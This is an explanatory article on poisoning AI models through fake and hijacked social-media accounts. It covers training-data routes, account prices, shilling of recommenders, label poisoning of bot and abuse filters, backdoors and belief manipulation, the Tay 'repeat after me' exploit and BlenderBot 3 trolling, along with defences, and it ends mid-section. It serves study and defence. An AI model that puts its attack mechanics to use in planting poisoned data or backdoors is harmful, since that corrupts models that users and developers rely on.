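# Poisoning AI models through fake and hijacked social-media accounts

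## How posts from user accounts become training data

Data poisoning means putting material into a model's training data to change what the model does. The model may be a recommender that ranks videos, a classifier that picks out spam, or a large language model like those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. All of them learn from examples, and many of the examples are user-generated content, meaning the posts, comments, reviews, edits and profiles that a site's users write. Anyone with an account can add to this content, and one actor with a thousand accounts can pose as many independent users, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack.

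Researchers have changed the behaviour of models by planting text in their training data. Outside the laboratory, people have flooded websites with text that may or may not have reached any model. To tell these cases apart, readers need to know something about how a post gets from an account into a model.

### Training and looking things up

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in a huge collection of text. After each batch of text, the training program adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to improve the predictions slightly. Fine-tuning then uses a smaller, selected dataset to shape how the model answers.

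The blogger vgel, in *I'm worried about adversarial training data*, gave a small demonstration of poisoning at the fine-tuning stage. The demonstration used GPT-2, an early OpenAI model with 117 million parameters, and a public set of 51,760 question-and-answer pairs. To that set vgel added 100 shuffled-in copies of one extra pair, which answered a question about breaking into a neighbour's wifi by recommending an invented app. After fine-tuning, the model recommended the app for that question, for reworded versions of it, and to someone who wanted a flight to New York. Ten copies did not produce the answer consistently. The model and dataset were small, so the result can't be carried over to pretraining on the web, but the general mechanism is the same. Training stores the recommendation in the model's weights, where it remains without further action by the attacker.

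Posts can also reach a model through retrieval, in which a trained model searches for pages while answering and reads them along with the user's question. This doesn't change the model's weights, and if a moderator deletes a post, the next search may not find it. The same post can reach a model through both training and retrieval. Fortune (2024) reported that Reddit's agreements with Google and OpenAI allow Reddit results to appear in Google searches and in ChatGPT's responses. A chatbot that repeats a claim from a Reddit thread may therefore have just retrieved the thread, so the answer alone is poor evidence that anyone poisoned its training.

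### Four routes for one post

When someone posts a comment praising a water filter on an open web page, a crawler (a program that fetches pages one after another) may copy it. Developers run their own crawlers and also use Common Crawl, a public repository of crawled pages. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure required by European Union law, lists text from Common Crawl and pages that the company's GPTBot collected up to May 2026. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, lists Common Crawl and the company's ClaudeBot. The collected pages then go through a curation pipeline, which extracts, filters and deduplicates them before training, and a comment can drop out at any of these steps.

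Both companies write that their crawlers respect robots.txt, the file where a site's owner lists what crawlers should not access (Anthropic adds "where appropriate"), and that they do not get around paywalls or passwords. A login wall should therefore keep these crawlers from collecting posts. Reddit plans to require more visitors to log in, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Reddit Stock Drops Over 33% After Declining Google Search Traffic*. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025, alleging that it had scraped user comments to train Claude.

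The water-filter comment can also reach a developer through a sale. Fortune reported that Reddit signed data licences in January 2024 worth a total of $203 million over several years. Google reportedly pays $60 million a year to train on Reddit's discussions. In July 2026, IBTimes UK's *Why Reddit Stock Is Dropping* reported that this agreement was close to expiry and that Reddit's executives were debating whether renewal was in the company's interest. Reddit had reportedly not made a final decision. The sums are small beside Reddit's advertising revenue. Barchart's *Reddit Could Limit Google's Access to Its Content* puts "other revenue", which includes the licences, at $39 million out of $663 million in the first quarter of 2026.

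OpenAI also has a licence, which IBTimes UK describes as permission to train ChatGPT on Reddit discussions. OpenAI's description of its partnerships in general is less specific. On the EU form, it ticked "other" rather than "yes" or "no" for licensing agreements, and explained that a partnership may include the right to display a partner's content, access to non-public material such as archives, or both. A licence may thus cover retrieval, training, or both, and outsiders mostly can't tell which.

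The owners of Facebook, Instagram and X need neither a crawler nor a licence to train AI models on comments posted there. Meta began using its European users' public posts and comments on 27 May 2025 unless they opted out, but excluded private WhatsApp conversations, as Fortune (2025) reported shortly beforehand. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises Meta in the EU, had found problems with an earlier version of the plan, and Meta paused it. The regulator then asked for a report by October 2025 on how well the safeguards were working, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Meta to report to DPC on AI-model training* (2025). Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for its model Muse Spark lists publicly shared posts from Instagram and Facebook.

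X's position is less clear. In 2024 the company promised never to train its chatbot Grok on the public posts of users in the EU, after the same Irish regulator had taken it to court (Engadget, *X won't train Grok on EU users' public posts*). In Switzerland, outside the EU, the regulator settled for a right to object (FDPIC, *Conclusion of preliminary investigation X formerly Twitter*, 2025). Grok's developer, xAI, has since become SpacexAI. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), updated in August for Grok 4.6, includes X posts in the pretraining data. In it, the company writes that it does not train on posts from users who have opted out, but does not mention the promise to EU users.

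The last route is through conversations with chatbots rather than the public web. A user can praise the water filter in a chat, for example by correcting an answer, or press thumbs-up when the chatbot recommends it. Anthropic writes that it may train on chats if the user sends feedback through such buttons or otherwise allows it. Since 25 September 2025, users have allowed it by default unless they switch a setting off. Open Terms Archive's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* explains that the company may still process conversations that opted-out users report as feedback. OpenAI may train on conversations in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, subject to opt-outs, and SpacexAI has a similar policy for Grok. CryptoSlate's *X claims the right to share your private AI chats with everyone* reports that X's 2026 terms cover prompts and outputs and call access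 to the service "sufficient compensation". Meta also trains on people's interactions with its AI features. A chatbot account can therefore be useful to a Sybil attacker for the same reason as a Reddit account, because what the attacker writes there may become training data.

### How much of the data is social

One older model gives an idea of how large the social part can get. El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2022), in *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models*, report the make-up of the training data for PaLM, Google's large language model of 2022: 50% social-media conversations, 27% web pages, 13% books and 4% Wikipedia. They explain the appetite for such text by its supply. The world has around 10⁸ books of about 10⁵ words each, or 10¹³ words. A billion people typing 300 words a day would write about 10¹⁵ words in a decade, a hundred times as much. (A good part of that would be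 private messages, so the sum overstates what a developer can lawfully collect.)

Other models used quite different mixes of training data. According to figures that vgel quotes, Meta's 2023 model LLaMA drew 82% of its data from two filtered versions of Common Crawl and 2% from Stack Exchange's question-and-answer sites. The figures don't show how much of the 82% was comments and forum posts.

For current models, nobody outside the companies can work out the share. Under the EU's template, developers are meant to list the top 10% of domains they have scraped, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. But AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) found no provider that named the specific websites it crawls. OpenAI mentions "community and general-interest sites" among others, and Anthropic's list includes technical documentation,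 reference sites and mathematics. SpacexAI's update, five days after that assessment, does name one site, X.

The disclosures are no clearer about the size of the training data. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI all report "more than 10 trillion" tokens of text, a band with no upper limit. Maynard, in *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record*, points out that an open model with three billion parameters falls into the same band. In his comparison, Meta, OpenAI and xAI reported using all six kinds of source, including user data and their own crawlers, while the Swiss model Apertus used only public datasets. The 50% figure for PaLM is therefore historical, and no developer of a leading model has published a newer one.

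### Who the attacker is

A compromised account is a real person's account that an attacker has taken over. Unlike a new account, it comes with years of ordinary posts, which the attacker can edit, and perhaps some standing in a community. A report published by Ofcom, the British communications regulator, recommends a second login step, which can greatly reduce the risk of such takeovers.

Software or hired people run synthetic accounts under invented identities. These accounts are cheap but have no history, so sellers also offer aged accounts, which have been kept for a while so that they look established. A paid account belongs to a real person who posts or votes for money. vgel worries about a closely related tactic, in which an attacker pays the gig workers who write fine-tuning examples to slip in a few bad ones.

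On most social sites, any of these accounts can post, comment and vote, but can edit only its own text, whereas on a wiki it can edit other people's too. Developers sometimes use votes to choose or order training text. LLaMA's training data, for example, listed Stack Exchange answers in order of score. El-Mhamdi and colleagues count likes and shares from fake users as a form of poisoning, especially for search and recommendation.

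To test how far users can rewrite an account's past, Tsoukaladelis and Nikiforakis, in *Manufactured Narratives*, opened two accounts on each of eleven platforms and checked eighteen features. All eleven platforms let users change the profile picture, and all but Reddit let them change the displayed name. Eight let users edit a post's text. Six of those marked the edit openly, Facebook showed the notice only in a sub-menu, and WordPress.com did not mark it. Facebook and WordPress.com also accepted backdated posts, but no platform let users change an account's creation date. The researchers judged ten of the eleven platforms susceptible to an attacker who builds a "puppet" profile in advance and later gives it a real person's name.

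They worried that journalists might mistake such a profile for the real history of someone in the news. A crawler is in some ways easier to mislead than a journalist, since it copies the page as it appears that day, and an "edited" label helps only if the curation pipeline keeps and uses it. An edit affects only later crawls, though. The experiment used two accounts per platform to test what the settings permit, so it doesn't measure how often people make such edits.

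An attacker can learn only part of how a developer assembles its training data. The public filings name the crawlers and give rough collection dates, but they don't reveal which pages the crawlers took, what the filters removed, or how heavily the developer weighted each source. The attacker also can't see the model's weights. AI Accountability Lab complains that most developers cite Common Crawl without giving the version. The missing details frustrate copyright holders, but they must also make poisoning harder.

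The delay between posting and training used to be another obstacle. When vgel wrote, LLaMA's latest crawl data came from 2020 and OpenAI's models had a 2021 cut-off, so newly planted text would have taken years to reach a model. OpenAI put GPT-6 Astra on the European market on 3 September 2026 with data collected as late as 6 August. An attacker can now post, question the next model, and adjust within months.

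The most specific aim an attacker can have is a backdoor, a behaviour that the model learns in training and shows only when a certain phrase, the trigger, is present. In ordinary use the model seems normal. Belief manipulation needs no trigger and makes a model favour a claim, a brand or a side whenever the subject comes up, as with vgel's imaginary app. An attacker may also just want to make the model worse for everybody. An attack with one aim can accidentally achieve another. For example, a model that recommends a hacking app to someone booking a flight is both biased and malfunctioning.

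Belief manipulation is hard to filter out because honest users also disagree with one another, so a planted opinion looks like one more opinion. El-Mhamdi and colleagues give the example of "the greatest of all time tennis player is", which honest users complete with different names. They argue that a model can't have both the highest accuracy and strong security, based on this variety among users and on known statistical limits on estimating even a simple average when some of the data is corrupt. Their argument is theoretical and does not establish how many fake users it would take to shift a particular model.

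### What fake accounts cost, and how many there are

Most platforms send a code to a phone number before they open an account, and some vendors sell ways past that check. The University of Cambridge tracks their prices daily in the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which covers more than 500 platforms. *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (University of Cambridge, December 2025) reports that the average price of one verification over the year to July 2025 was $0.26 for the United States, $0.10 for the United Kingdom, $0.08 for Russia and $4.93 for Japan. The researchers attributed the Japanese and Australian prices to SIM card costs and photo ID rules. By platform, the global averages were $0.08 for Meta, $0.10 for X and Instagram, and about $1 for WhatsApp.

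At ten cents each, a thousand phone verifications for X cost $100. When the Cambridge team tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, 21% of attempts worked with one large supplier and over 90% with another. At the lower rate, ten cents per attempt comes to nearly fifty cents per verified account. That covers only the phone check, and the operator must still get the account past the platform's later checks and produce posts for it.

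Fake activity is also for sale. The Cambridge Online Trust & Safety Index's *Methodology* cites a NATO-affiliated study from 2022/23 in which €10 bought 90,000 views, 10,000 likes or 200 comments. A fake comment therefore cost five cents, fifty times as much as a fake like.

The prevalence of fake accounts is much harder to measure than their price. Facebook removed 6 billion fake accounts in 2019, a figure that El-Mhamdi and colleagues cite, but this includes only the accounts that Facebook caught. The Cambridge index records millions of verifications in stock for the United States and the United Kingdom, but buyers may never use them. One group of researchers uncovered a network of 1,140 accounts on X that used generative AI to help hold automated conversations. None of these numbers gives the share of a platform's active accounts that are fake, let alone the share of its text that such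 accounts write.

### Accounts, documents and shares

A claim that an attacker controlled 1% of the data is ambiguous unless it specifies whether the percentage refers to users, documents or tokens. Suppose a forum has 100,000 users, 1,000 of them synthetic, and each synthetic account writes one comment of 100 tokens. The attacker controls 1% of the users. If all the comments are in one thread, a crawler may save them as a single document. If they are spread over 1,000 threads, they appear in 1,000 documents, which consist mostly of text from honest users. In both cases, the comments total 100,000 tokens, so in a training set of 10 trillion tokens the poison rate is one in 100 million.

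The relevant measure depends on the system. A recommender that gives each user's ratings equal weight is sensitive to the share of users an attacker controls. Pretraining uses only the text, so nobody needs to know how many accounts posted it, and deduplication can reduce the number of copies. OpenAI and SpacexAI both report deduplicating public datasets. Deduplication would have reduced vgel's 100 identical copies to one.

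A bigger ambiguity in that experiment is whether the result depended on the number of poisoned copies or their share of the training data. The 100 copies made up 0.2% of the examples, and vgel varied the number of copies while keeping the clean data the same size, so the count and the share rose together. The difference matters for an attack on a training set of trillions of tokens, because 0.2% of 10 trillion tokens is 20 billion tokens, while one person could type 100 documents in an afternoon. Separating the two requires an experiment that holds the number of poisoned documents fixed while the clean data grows.

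## Fake profiles against recommenders, bot detectors and abuse filters

Researchers call the oldest form of poisoning through accounts "shilling". Someone sets up fake profiles on a site that recommends films, books or products, and the ratings from those profiles change what the site recommends to everybody else. The aim can be to get an item recommended more often, which is called a push attack, or less often, which is called a nuke attack.

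### How fake ratings move a recommendation

Many recommenders rely on collaborative filtering, which assumes that people who agreed in the past will agree again. To predict how much Ana will like a film, a neighbour-based recommender finds users who have rated it and whose other ratings resemble hers. For each neighbour, it calculates how far their rating of the film is above or below their average rating. It then averages these differences, giving more weight to the neighbours most similar to Ana, and adds the result to Ana's average rating.

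Suppose that Ana's average is 3.5 stars out of 5, and that three real people and two fake profiles have rated an obscure film:

| Neighbour | Similarity to Ana | Usual rating | Rating of the film | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 0.8 | 3.5 | 2 | −1.5 |
| Carla | 0.6 | 3.0 | 3 | 0 |
| Dev | 0.6 | 4.0 | 3 | −1.0 |
| Fake 1 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 5 | +1.5 |
| Fake 2 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 5 | +1.5 |

For the real neighbours, the weighted differences add up to (0.8 × −1.5) + (0.6 × 0) + (0.6 × −1.0) = −1.8. Dividing by the total weight of 2.0 gives −0.9, so the recommender predicts 2.6 stars and leaves the film off Ana's list. The two fakes add 1.5 to the sum and 1.0 to the total weight, so the average difference becomes −0.3 ÷ 3.0 = −0.1 and the prediction rises to 3.4 stars. Two more fakes would raise it to 3.8.

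The fakes resemble Ana less than her real neighbours do, but the recommender still counts them because so few people have rated the film. Recommenders of this type usually count only a limited number of the nearest neighbours, so the fakes would be left out if hundreds of people with Ana's tastes had rated it.

Lam and Riedl (2004), in *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, tested such attacks on 999,799 ratings of 3,404 films by 7,463 users of MovieLens, a film recommender that their group at the University of Minnesota runs. They added 25, 50 or 100 fake users, who gave 22 target films either the highest possible rating to push them or the lowest to nuke them. The fake users also rated every other film at random, and in the stronger version of the attack these ratings were centred on each film's real average.

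Adding 25 of the stronger fakes raised the predictions for pushed films by 1.03 stars on average, and adding 100 raised them by 1.30. A user's top 40 contained an average of 0.57 of the 22 target films before the attack and roughly eleven after 100 fakes had joined. A different algorithm, which compares films with one another instead of comparing users, was much less affected, with a rise of 0.47 stars. The cruder nuke attack backfired on that algorithm, and the films it was meant to demote appeared in the top 40 more than three times as often.

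A hundred fake users made up only 1.3% of all users. But each rated all 3,404 films, while the average real user had rated 134, so the fakes supplied about a quarter of all the ratings. Lam and Riedl acknowledge that an operator could easily have spotted accounts with so many ratings. The attack would have been harder to detect from the standard accuracy measure, because the average error across all predictions grew by at most 0.023 stars.

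The damage could also spread through honest users. Lam and Riedl cite an earlier experiment in which people shifted their ratings towards the prediction the site displayed, even when the experimenters had manipulated it. New films are especially vulnerable because they have few ratings, and Lam and Riedl suggest starting them with ratings from trusted critics or volunteers. One long-time MovieLens user was convinced that people were already shilling new films there, but the researchers looked hard for signs of it and found none.

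Language models have since made fake profiles more lifelike. *LLM-Based User Simulation for Low-Knowledge Shilling Attacks on Recommender Systems* (Gu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack in which a language model plays fake users who both rate and review products, because some recommenders also analyse the text of reviews. The attack did better than earlier ones that also needed no access to the site's internal data.

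Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems*, had one program coordinate a whole group of fake users. In one test on a smaller MovieLens dataset, an unpopular film appeared in the top-ten recommendations of 1.8 out of every 1,000 test users before the attack and 40 out of every 1,000 afterwards. The best earlier method reached 13.6 out of every 1,000 with the same number of fake users. Five detection programs found only 30 to 35% of the new fake profiles, compared with 62 to 92% of those from three earlier attacks. The researchers used stored data and recommenders they had trained themselves, so the fake users did not have to pass a live site's phone checks or account reviews.

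### Who writes the label

A recommender treats a rating as a true record of the user's taste, so an attacker who submits fake ratings directly writes its training data. A classifier learns from posts or accounts with labels such as "abusive" or "bot". The attacker may control the post or account, but someone else often supplies the label.

Developers often pay annotators to write labels. *Analysis of the Impact of Poisoned Data within Twitter Classification Models* (Price, 2019) describes how this worked for Perspective, a tool from Google and its sister company Jigsaw that scores comments for abusiveness. The developers collected millions of comments from publishers and asked panels of ten people to rate them. Someone with an account on a publisher's site could write a comment but could not rate it. To influence the rating, an attacker would have to become an annotator or bribe one, as in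 vgel's scenario of bribed gig workers, and would then control one of the ten ratings.

A platform can also reuse its moderators' decisions as labels. Fake accounts can influence those decisions indirectly by reporting posts, because which posts a moderator looks at depends partly on reports. A moderator in a hurry may also take fifty reports as a sign that something is wrong with a post.

User reports are the only labels that ordinary account holders can write. If a platform labels a comment abusive once five users have reported it, and trains its filter on those labels, five fake accounts can mislabel any comment. If they keep falsely reporting one political group's comments, the next version of the filter may learn to remove comments that sound like that group's.

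Teaching the filter to let abuse through is harder, because fake accounts can't withdraw other people's reports. They would have to post abuse where nobody reports it, and the platform would have to count unreported comments as harmless. A platform's exposure depends mainly on whether anyone checks the reports before training. The platform could also give more weight to users whose past reports moderators upheld, so that reports from new fake accounts would count for little.

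People have also tried to mislead a filter with posts alone. In 2016, users of 4chan's politics board launched "Operation Google" against Perspective. *Evolving Hate Speech Online* (2025) cites it as an example of poisoning in which people replace toxic words with harmless ones. If annotators recognized the code, a filter could learn to treat innocent words as abuse, and if they didn't, it could learn that the coded insults were fine. Either outcome requires the posts to enter the training data; otherwise, the campaign was only a way to evade a finished filter. According to Price, Perspective's training data came from publishers' comment sections, so posts that stayed on 4chan would not have been in it.

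### A Twitter bot detector

Price's own experiment, for a master's thesis at Tallinn University of Technology, concerned classifiers that tell bots from people on Twitter. The data came from a public collection that Cresci and colleagues had assembled by 2017. They bought 3,351 fake followers from three online shops, so they didn't need annotators to label those accounts. They also contacted users at random and confirmed that 3,474 were human. Two other groups contained spambots and "social bots", which imitate real users more closely.

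Price trained three standard types of model on ten features of each account, such as how many tweets it had liked and how many accounts it followed. On clean data, the models classified 93 to 98% of accounts correctly, depending on the type of model and bot.

Price poisoned the data by copying a random 1% to 20% of the accounts, giving each copy the wrong label, and adding the copies to the original data. Accuracy fell by up to 20%, in the worst case to about 75%. A generalised linear model, which adds up the features with a weight for each, was affected most. A nearest-neighbour model, which gives an account the majority label of the accounts most like it, was affected least. This makes sense because correct labels still outnumber randomly scattered wrong ones in most neighbourhoods.

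The measured drop probably overstates the harm to the model. Price does not make clear whether the test data was free of mislabelled copies. At the highest setting, these copies made up a sixth of the enlarged dataset. If they made up the same share of the test data, even a perfect detector would have scored only 83%, because a sixth of the test labels would have been wrong. Much of the drop could then come from those labels rather than from harm to the model.

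Price also tried an attack that left the labels alone. Having liked very few tweets was a strong sign of a bot, so Price added copies of up to 30% of the accounts to the data and raised the number of tweets each copied bot had liked by up to 2,500. A bot's operator could do the same by having it like more tweets. Price trained nine models (three types for each of three kinds of bot), and performance did not drop significantly in eight of them. The exception was the linear model for spambots, whose accuracy tended to level off at around 80%, though its results were erratic. When 3% of the rows were slightly changed, average accuracy over ten models fell to 79.5%, but an eleventh and a twelfth model still scored 93% and 94%.

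The more reliable attack therefore required false labels, while the one open to any account holder mostly failed.

As a defence, Price discarded the 20% of accounts farthest from the average on the two most informative features, which removed most of the effect of the extra likes. This defence is less suited to false labels, because a mislabelled copy has the same features as its original, so a filter that uses only features will keep both or discard both.

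A filter can do better if it is built from trusted examples of each class. Paudice and colleagues, whose 2018 work Price summarises, selected a small set of such examples and used them to build a separate outlier detector for each class. In their test on spam emails, a 20% share of poisoned examples raised the error rate from 11.2% to 19.5%, and filtering brought it back to 11.2%. The method fails if the trusted examples are poisoned.

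Price admits that the attacker would need to know who is collecting the data, when, and who labels it. The thesis proposes infiltrating the labelling, since many researchers hire strangers to do it through sites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. Infiltration would not have worked on the fake followers that Cresci and colleagues bought. A bot's operator might have got the bot labelled as genuine by personally answering the researchers' message, but only if the researchers had happened to pick that account.

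Attackers can sometimes make their posts more likely to be collected. Price cites work by Morstatter and colleagues on the 1% sample of public tweets that Twitter offered to researchers. Twitter chose the tweets by the millisecond at which they were created, so a program could time its posts to appear in the sample more often than they would by chance. This gives the attacker more examples in the data, but still no control over their labels.

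### A filter for misogynistic comments

A developer might notice a general loss of accuracy. *The perils of stealthy data poisoning attacks in misogynistic content moderation* (Enneifer, Baccini and colleagues, 2025) studies a narrower attack, meant to make a filter misclassify specific misogynistic comments but otherwise work as before.

Earlier attacks of this kind planted trigger phrases. Enneifer and colleagues instead used comments already in the training data. They searched for the target comment's "opponents", the training examples that push the model towards the wrong answer on it. Methods such as TracIn follow the model through its training to estimate how much learning from each comment increases its error on the target. For a misogynistic remark in the form of a joke, the opponents might be harmless jokes in similar words. The researchers then added copies or paraphrases of opponents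 to the training set.

They tested this on two datasets and found that a small fraction of malicious examples may be enough to make the filter misclassify a target while barely affecting how it classifies other comments. The attack also transferred between models, so an attacker might be able to prepare it without a copy of the platform's filter.

This attack may not require false labels. If an annotator marks a paraphrase of a harmless joke as harmless, the label is correct, but the paraphrase still poisons the model. Security researchers call an attack clean-label when each poisoned example is consistent with its label. According to *SAGE* (2026), such attacks survive inspections that would immediately expose a flipped label. Removing duplicates would catch the word-for-word copies but probably not the paraphrases.

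Disagreement over what counts as misogyny also makes poisoned labels harder to detect. United Nations University's *Defining and Detecting Online Misogyny* (2026) finds that disciplines don't agree on what misogyny includes or how to measure it. An annotator who finds an odd label in the data can't easily tell whether it comes from an attacker or from a colleague with a different view.

An outside attacker needs the filter's training data, or something close to it, to find the opponents. The attacker's comments must also enter the next training set, which is hard because a large platform can label only a small part of what people post. If it labels one comment in a thousand, getting 100 poisoned examples into the data takes about 100,000 comments. At five cents per fake comment, the price in the 2022/23 study, that would cost €5,000.

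That is a lot of money for one comment, especially since rewording the comment may work just as well. Price cites a 2017 test in which a tiny change to an insulting comment cut its Perspective score from 84% to 20%. Poisoning makes more sense for a slogan that many people will repeat word for word, or for an attacker who already works on the data.

The number of poisoned examples an attack needs also varies from target to target. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) criticises reporting only average success rates, because they hide how much harder some targets are than others. A comment that the filter only just catches should take fewer poisoned examples to get through than one full of slurs. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) studies linear classifiers, a simple type of model, and measures this difficulty as the smallest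 number of training labels that someone would have to change to reverse one decision. It also suggests that a user who objects to a decision could ask which few labels it depended on and contest any that are wrong.

Defenders can also work backwards from a filter's suspicious mistake to the training examples that contributed most to it. *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (2022) develops such a defence and tests it on poisoned film reviews, among other data. Those reviews contained garbled words that a human reader would have noticed. Well-written paraphrases would be harder to spot by eye, though their influence on the target might still reveal them. *SAGE* starts from verified examples and uses similarity to clean the rest, so it again depends on a small trusted set.

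### Why a language model is a different target

Small classifiers and recommenders have small training sets. A hundred fake accounts made up more than 1% of the users in Lam and Riedl's data, and a hundred false rows would be a similar share of a dataset with several thousand accounts. A hundred comments would be a far smaller share of a pretraining set with trillions of tokens. The share may not determine whether poisoning works at that scale, but an attacker can't assume that methods from small models will carry over.

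Developers also retrain small models often. Price notes that researchers regularly update bot detectors because bots keep changing their behaviour. Each update gives an attacker another chance to poison the data, and the attacker can quickly check whether the new filter lets a test post through. But the defender can also delete a bad batch of data and retrain the model cheaply. Pretraining a large language model again costs far more, so any poisoning may last for the life of the model.

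A comment on a web page is harder to get into training data than a MovieLens rating, which goes straight in, because the comment must first pass through the curation pipeline. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) models this pipeline in its study of text planted on ordinary websites.

In one respect, a language model is easier to poison than a bot detector. Price's attacker had to get past the people who decided which accounts were bots, but pretraining needs no annotators because the text itself provides the labels. Whoever writes a post therefore also writes its label, just as the author of a rating does on MovieLens.

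The recommender's operator, however, knows which account each rating came from and can look for accounts that have rated 3,404 films. Forum comments usually reach a pretraining set without their authors' posting histories, which offer the simplest way to tell whether a thousand accounts belong to one person or to many.

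## Chatbots that learn from their users: Tay, BlenderBot 3 and feedback votes

A company that runs a chatbot knows which account sent each message, just as the operator of a recommender knows who gave each rating. If it trains on its users' messages or votes, it can use an account's whole record to decide which messages or votes to trust. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, often cited to show what happens when a company trusts everyone, is a weaker example than its reputation suggests because much of its worst output involved no learning.

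### Sixteen hours of Tay

Microsoft released Tay, a research chatbot that imitated a 19-year-old American girl, on Twitter and two messaging services on 23 March 2016. Microsoft had designed it for 18- to 24-year-olds and trained it on anonymised public data. Fortune (2016) reported on launch day that Tay would also record its conversations to tailor its speech to each person. Xiaoice, a similar Microsoft chatbot in China, was already talking to 15 million people, apparently without serious trouble.

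Tay lasted about 16 hours and posted more than 96,000 tweets. Some praised Hitler or blamed Jews for the attacks of 11 September 2001. Microsoft took Tay offline around midnight and deleted many of the tweets.

The blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016) reconstructed the day from tweets and from posts on 4chan's politics board, which was also behind "Operation Google". The board's first thread about Tay appeared at 11:00. For almost six hours its users goaded Tay more or less at random, which amused them but, in the blogger's view, did not poison it. At about 16:50 a Twitter user discovered by chance an undocumented command that let anyone make Tay post whatever they wrote after "repeat after me". Instructions for using it were on the board five minutes later.

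In its first statement, which DW quoted, Microsoft blamed "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills". Two days after the launch, the company apologised and admitted a "critical oversight for this specific attack", but did not mention the repeat command.

### What Tay learned and what it repeated

The trolls poisoned Tay only if their messages changed what it wrote to other people. Tay repeated slurs when users told it to, but it could do this without any change to the model. It may also have adapted to individual users, as Microsoft had announced, but this would not have affected anyone else.

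The repeat command accounts for a good part of the scandal. The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) found that many of Tay's nastiest tweets were copies of what users had dictated. The blog Exploring Possibility Space first claimed that Tay had absorbed the dictated phrases and reused them in later conversations, but withdrew the claim the same day after a search for examples found none. The blog also warns that some press reports relied on the trolls' own pictures, which may have left out the command.

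The usual evidence that Tay learned from its users is a single tweet. During an unremarkable chat, a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, and Tay replied that Gervais had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". A later account in the AI Incident Database presents this as language Tay had picked up from the trolls. The user had apparently done nothing to prompt the reply, so Tay was probably not adapting to that user. But the words could as easily have come from the data Microsoft collected before the launch as from the trolls. The blogger thought the tweet looked like a typical machine-generated sentence of the time, with loosely related words dropped into a stock pattern.

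Tay also contradicted itself. The Verge pointed out that within 15 hours it called feminism a "cancer" and tweeted "i love feminism now", so if it was learning from the trolls, it was not learning a consistent view.

Quartz's *Microsoft's AI millennial chatbot became a racist jerk* reported at the time that it was unclear how much Tay had learned, and it is still unclear from public information. Outsiders don't know whether a developer wrote the repeat command as a fixed rule or the behaviour came from training. The blogger, who had no access to the code, guessed that it was left over from development. Tay did have some fixed rules, including a canned reply about Gamergate, an online campaign against women in video games. To find out whether the trolls poisoned Tay, someone with Microsoft's logs would have to check whether its replies to people who never used the command got worse during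 the day.

Exploring Possibility Space quotes a developer who had checked the logs of a different chatbot. That bot turned racist a day or two after its release, and the developer traced the change to one vitriolic user. The developer left the bot running, and after a few months of other conversations it was much less racist, with occasional lapses. This is only an anecdote from an online forum, but it is a clearer case of poisoning than Tay, and it took only one person with one account.

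### BlenderBot 3 and its trolls

In August 2022 Meta put BlenderBot 3, a chatbot with 175 billion parameters, on a public website for adults in the United States. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) cites Tay as a warning about hostile users. BlenderBot 3 could search the web and keep notes on the person it was talking to, but its weights did not change during conversations. Meta planned to train later versions on large batches of collected conversations, which gave its researchers time to clean the data first. Users could give each of the chatbot's messages a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and choose a reason for a thumbs-down, such as "off topic" or "rude".

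Some users trolled BlenderBot 3. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) analysed 227,637 conversations from its first three and a half months. They called a conversation adversarial if an automatic filter had flagged more than 5% of its messages, a cut-off they describe as relatively arbitrary. About a quarter of the conversations were adversarial by this measure. Paid reviewers judged 23% of the human messages in these conversations inappropriate, compared with 5% in the others.

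A model that imitates its users will therefore imitate some who behave badly. When the researchers trained a smaller version of the chatbot on all the human messages, an automatic measure of the quality of its replies fell from 83% to 79%.

### Judging the user along with the message

*Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) tested ways to filter out the trolls. In its benchmark, SafetyMix, users send messages and label each one "safe" or "unsafe", and a small classifier learns from the labels. Each experiment had 200 training messages from only about twenty users. Half were "helpers", who labelled everything correctly, and half were trolls, who gave the wrong label 80% of the time in the main test. The researchers created the trolls by changing labels in a clean dataset, so they knew which labels were false.

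The classifier's error rate on a clean test set was 4% when all the users were helpers and 31% when half were trolls.

One filter checked each message individually. The researchers divided the training data into several parts. For each part, they trained a model on the others and used it to predict the labels in that part. They then removed every message whose predicted label differed from the user's and trained the final classifier on the rest. This cut the error rate to 19%. The models used for checking had learned partly from the trolls' labels, so they missed some false labels and rejected some correct ones.

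A second filter used the same predictions but removed everything from a user if the model disagreed with too many of that user's labels. This did worse, with an error rate of 23%, partly because it also removed the trolls' correct labels. The best filter combined the two methods. It removed the most suspicious users completely, then removed individual suspicious messages from everyone else, and the error rate fell to 12%. A perfect filter that removed only the false labels would have reached 8%.

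Ju and colleagues also tried a softer method, which gives each message a score:

score = α × (trust in this label) + (1 − α) × (average trust in the user's other labels)

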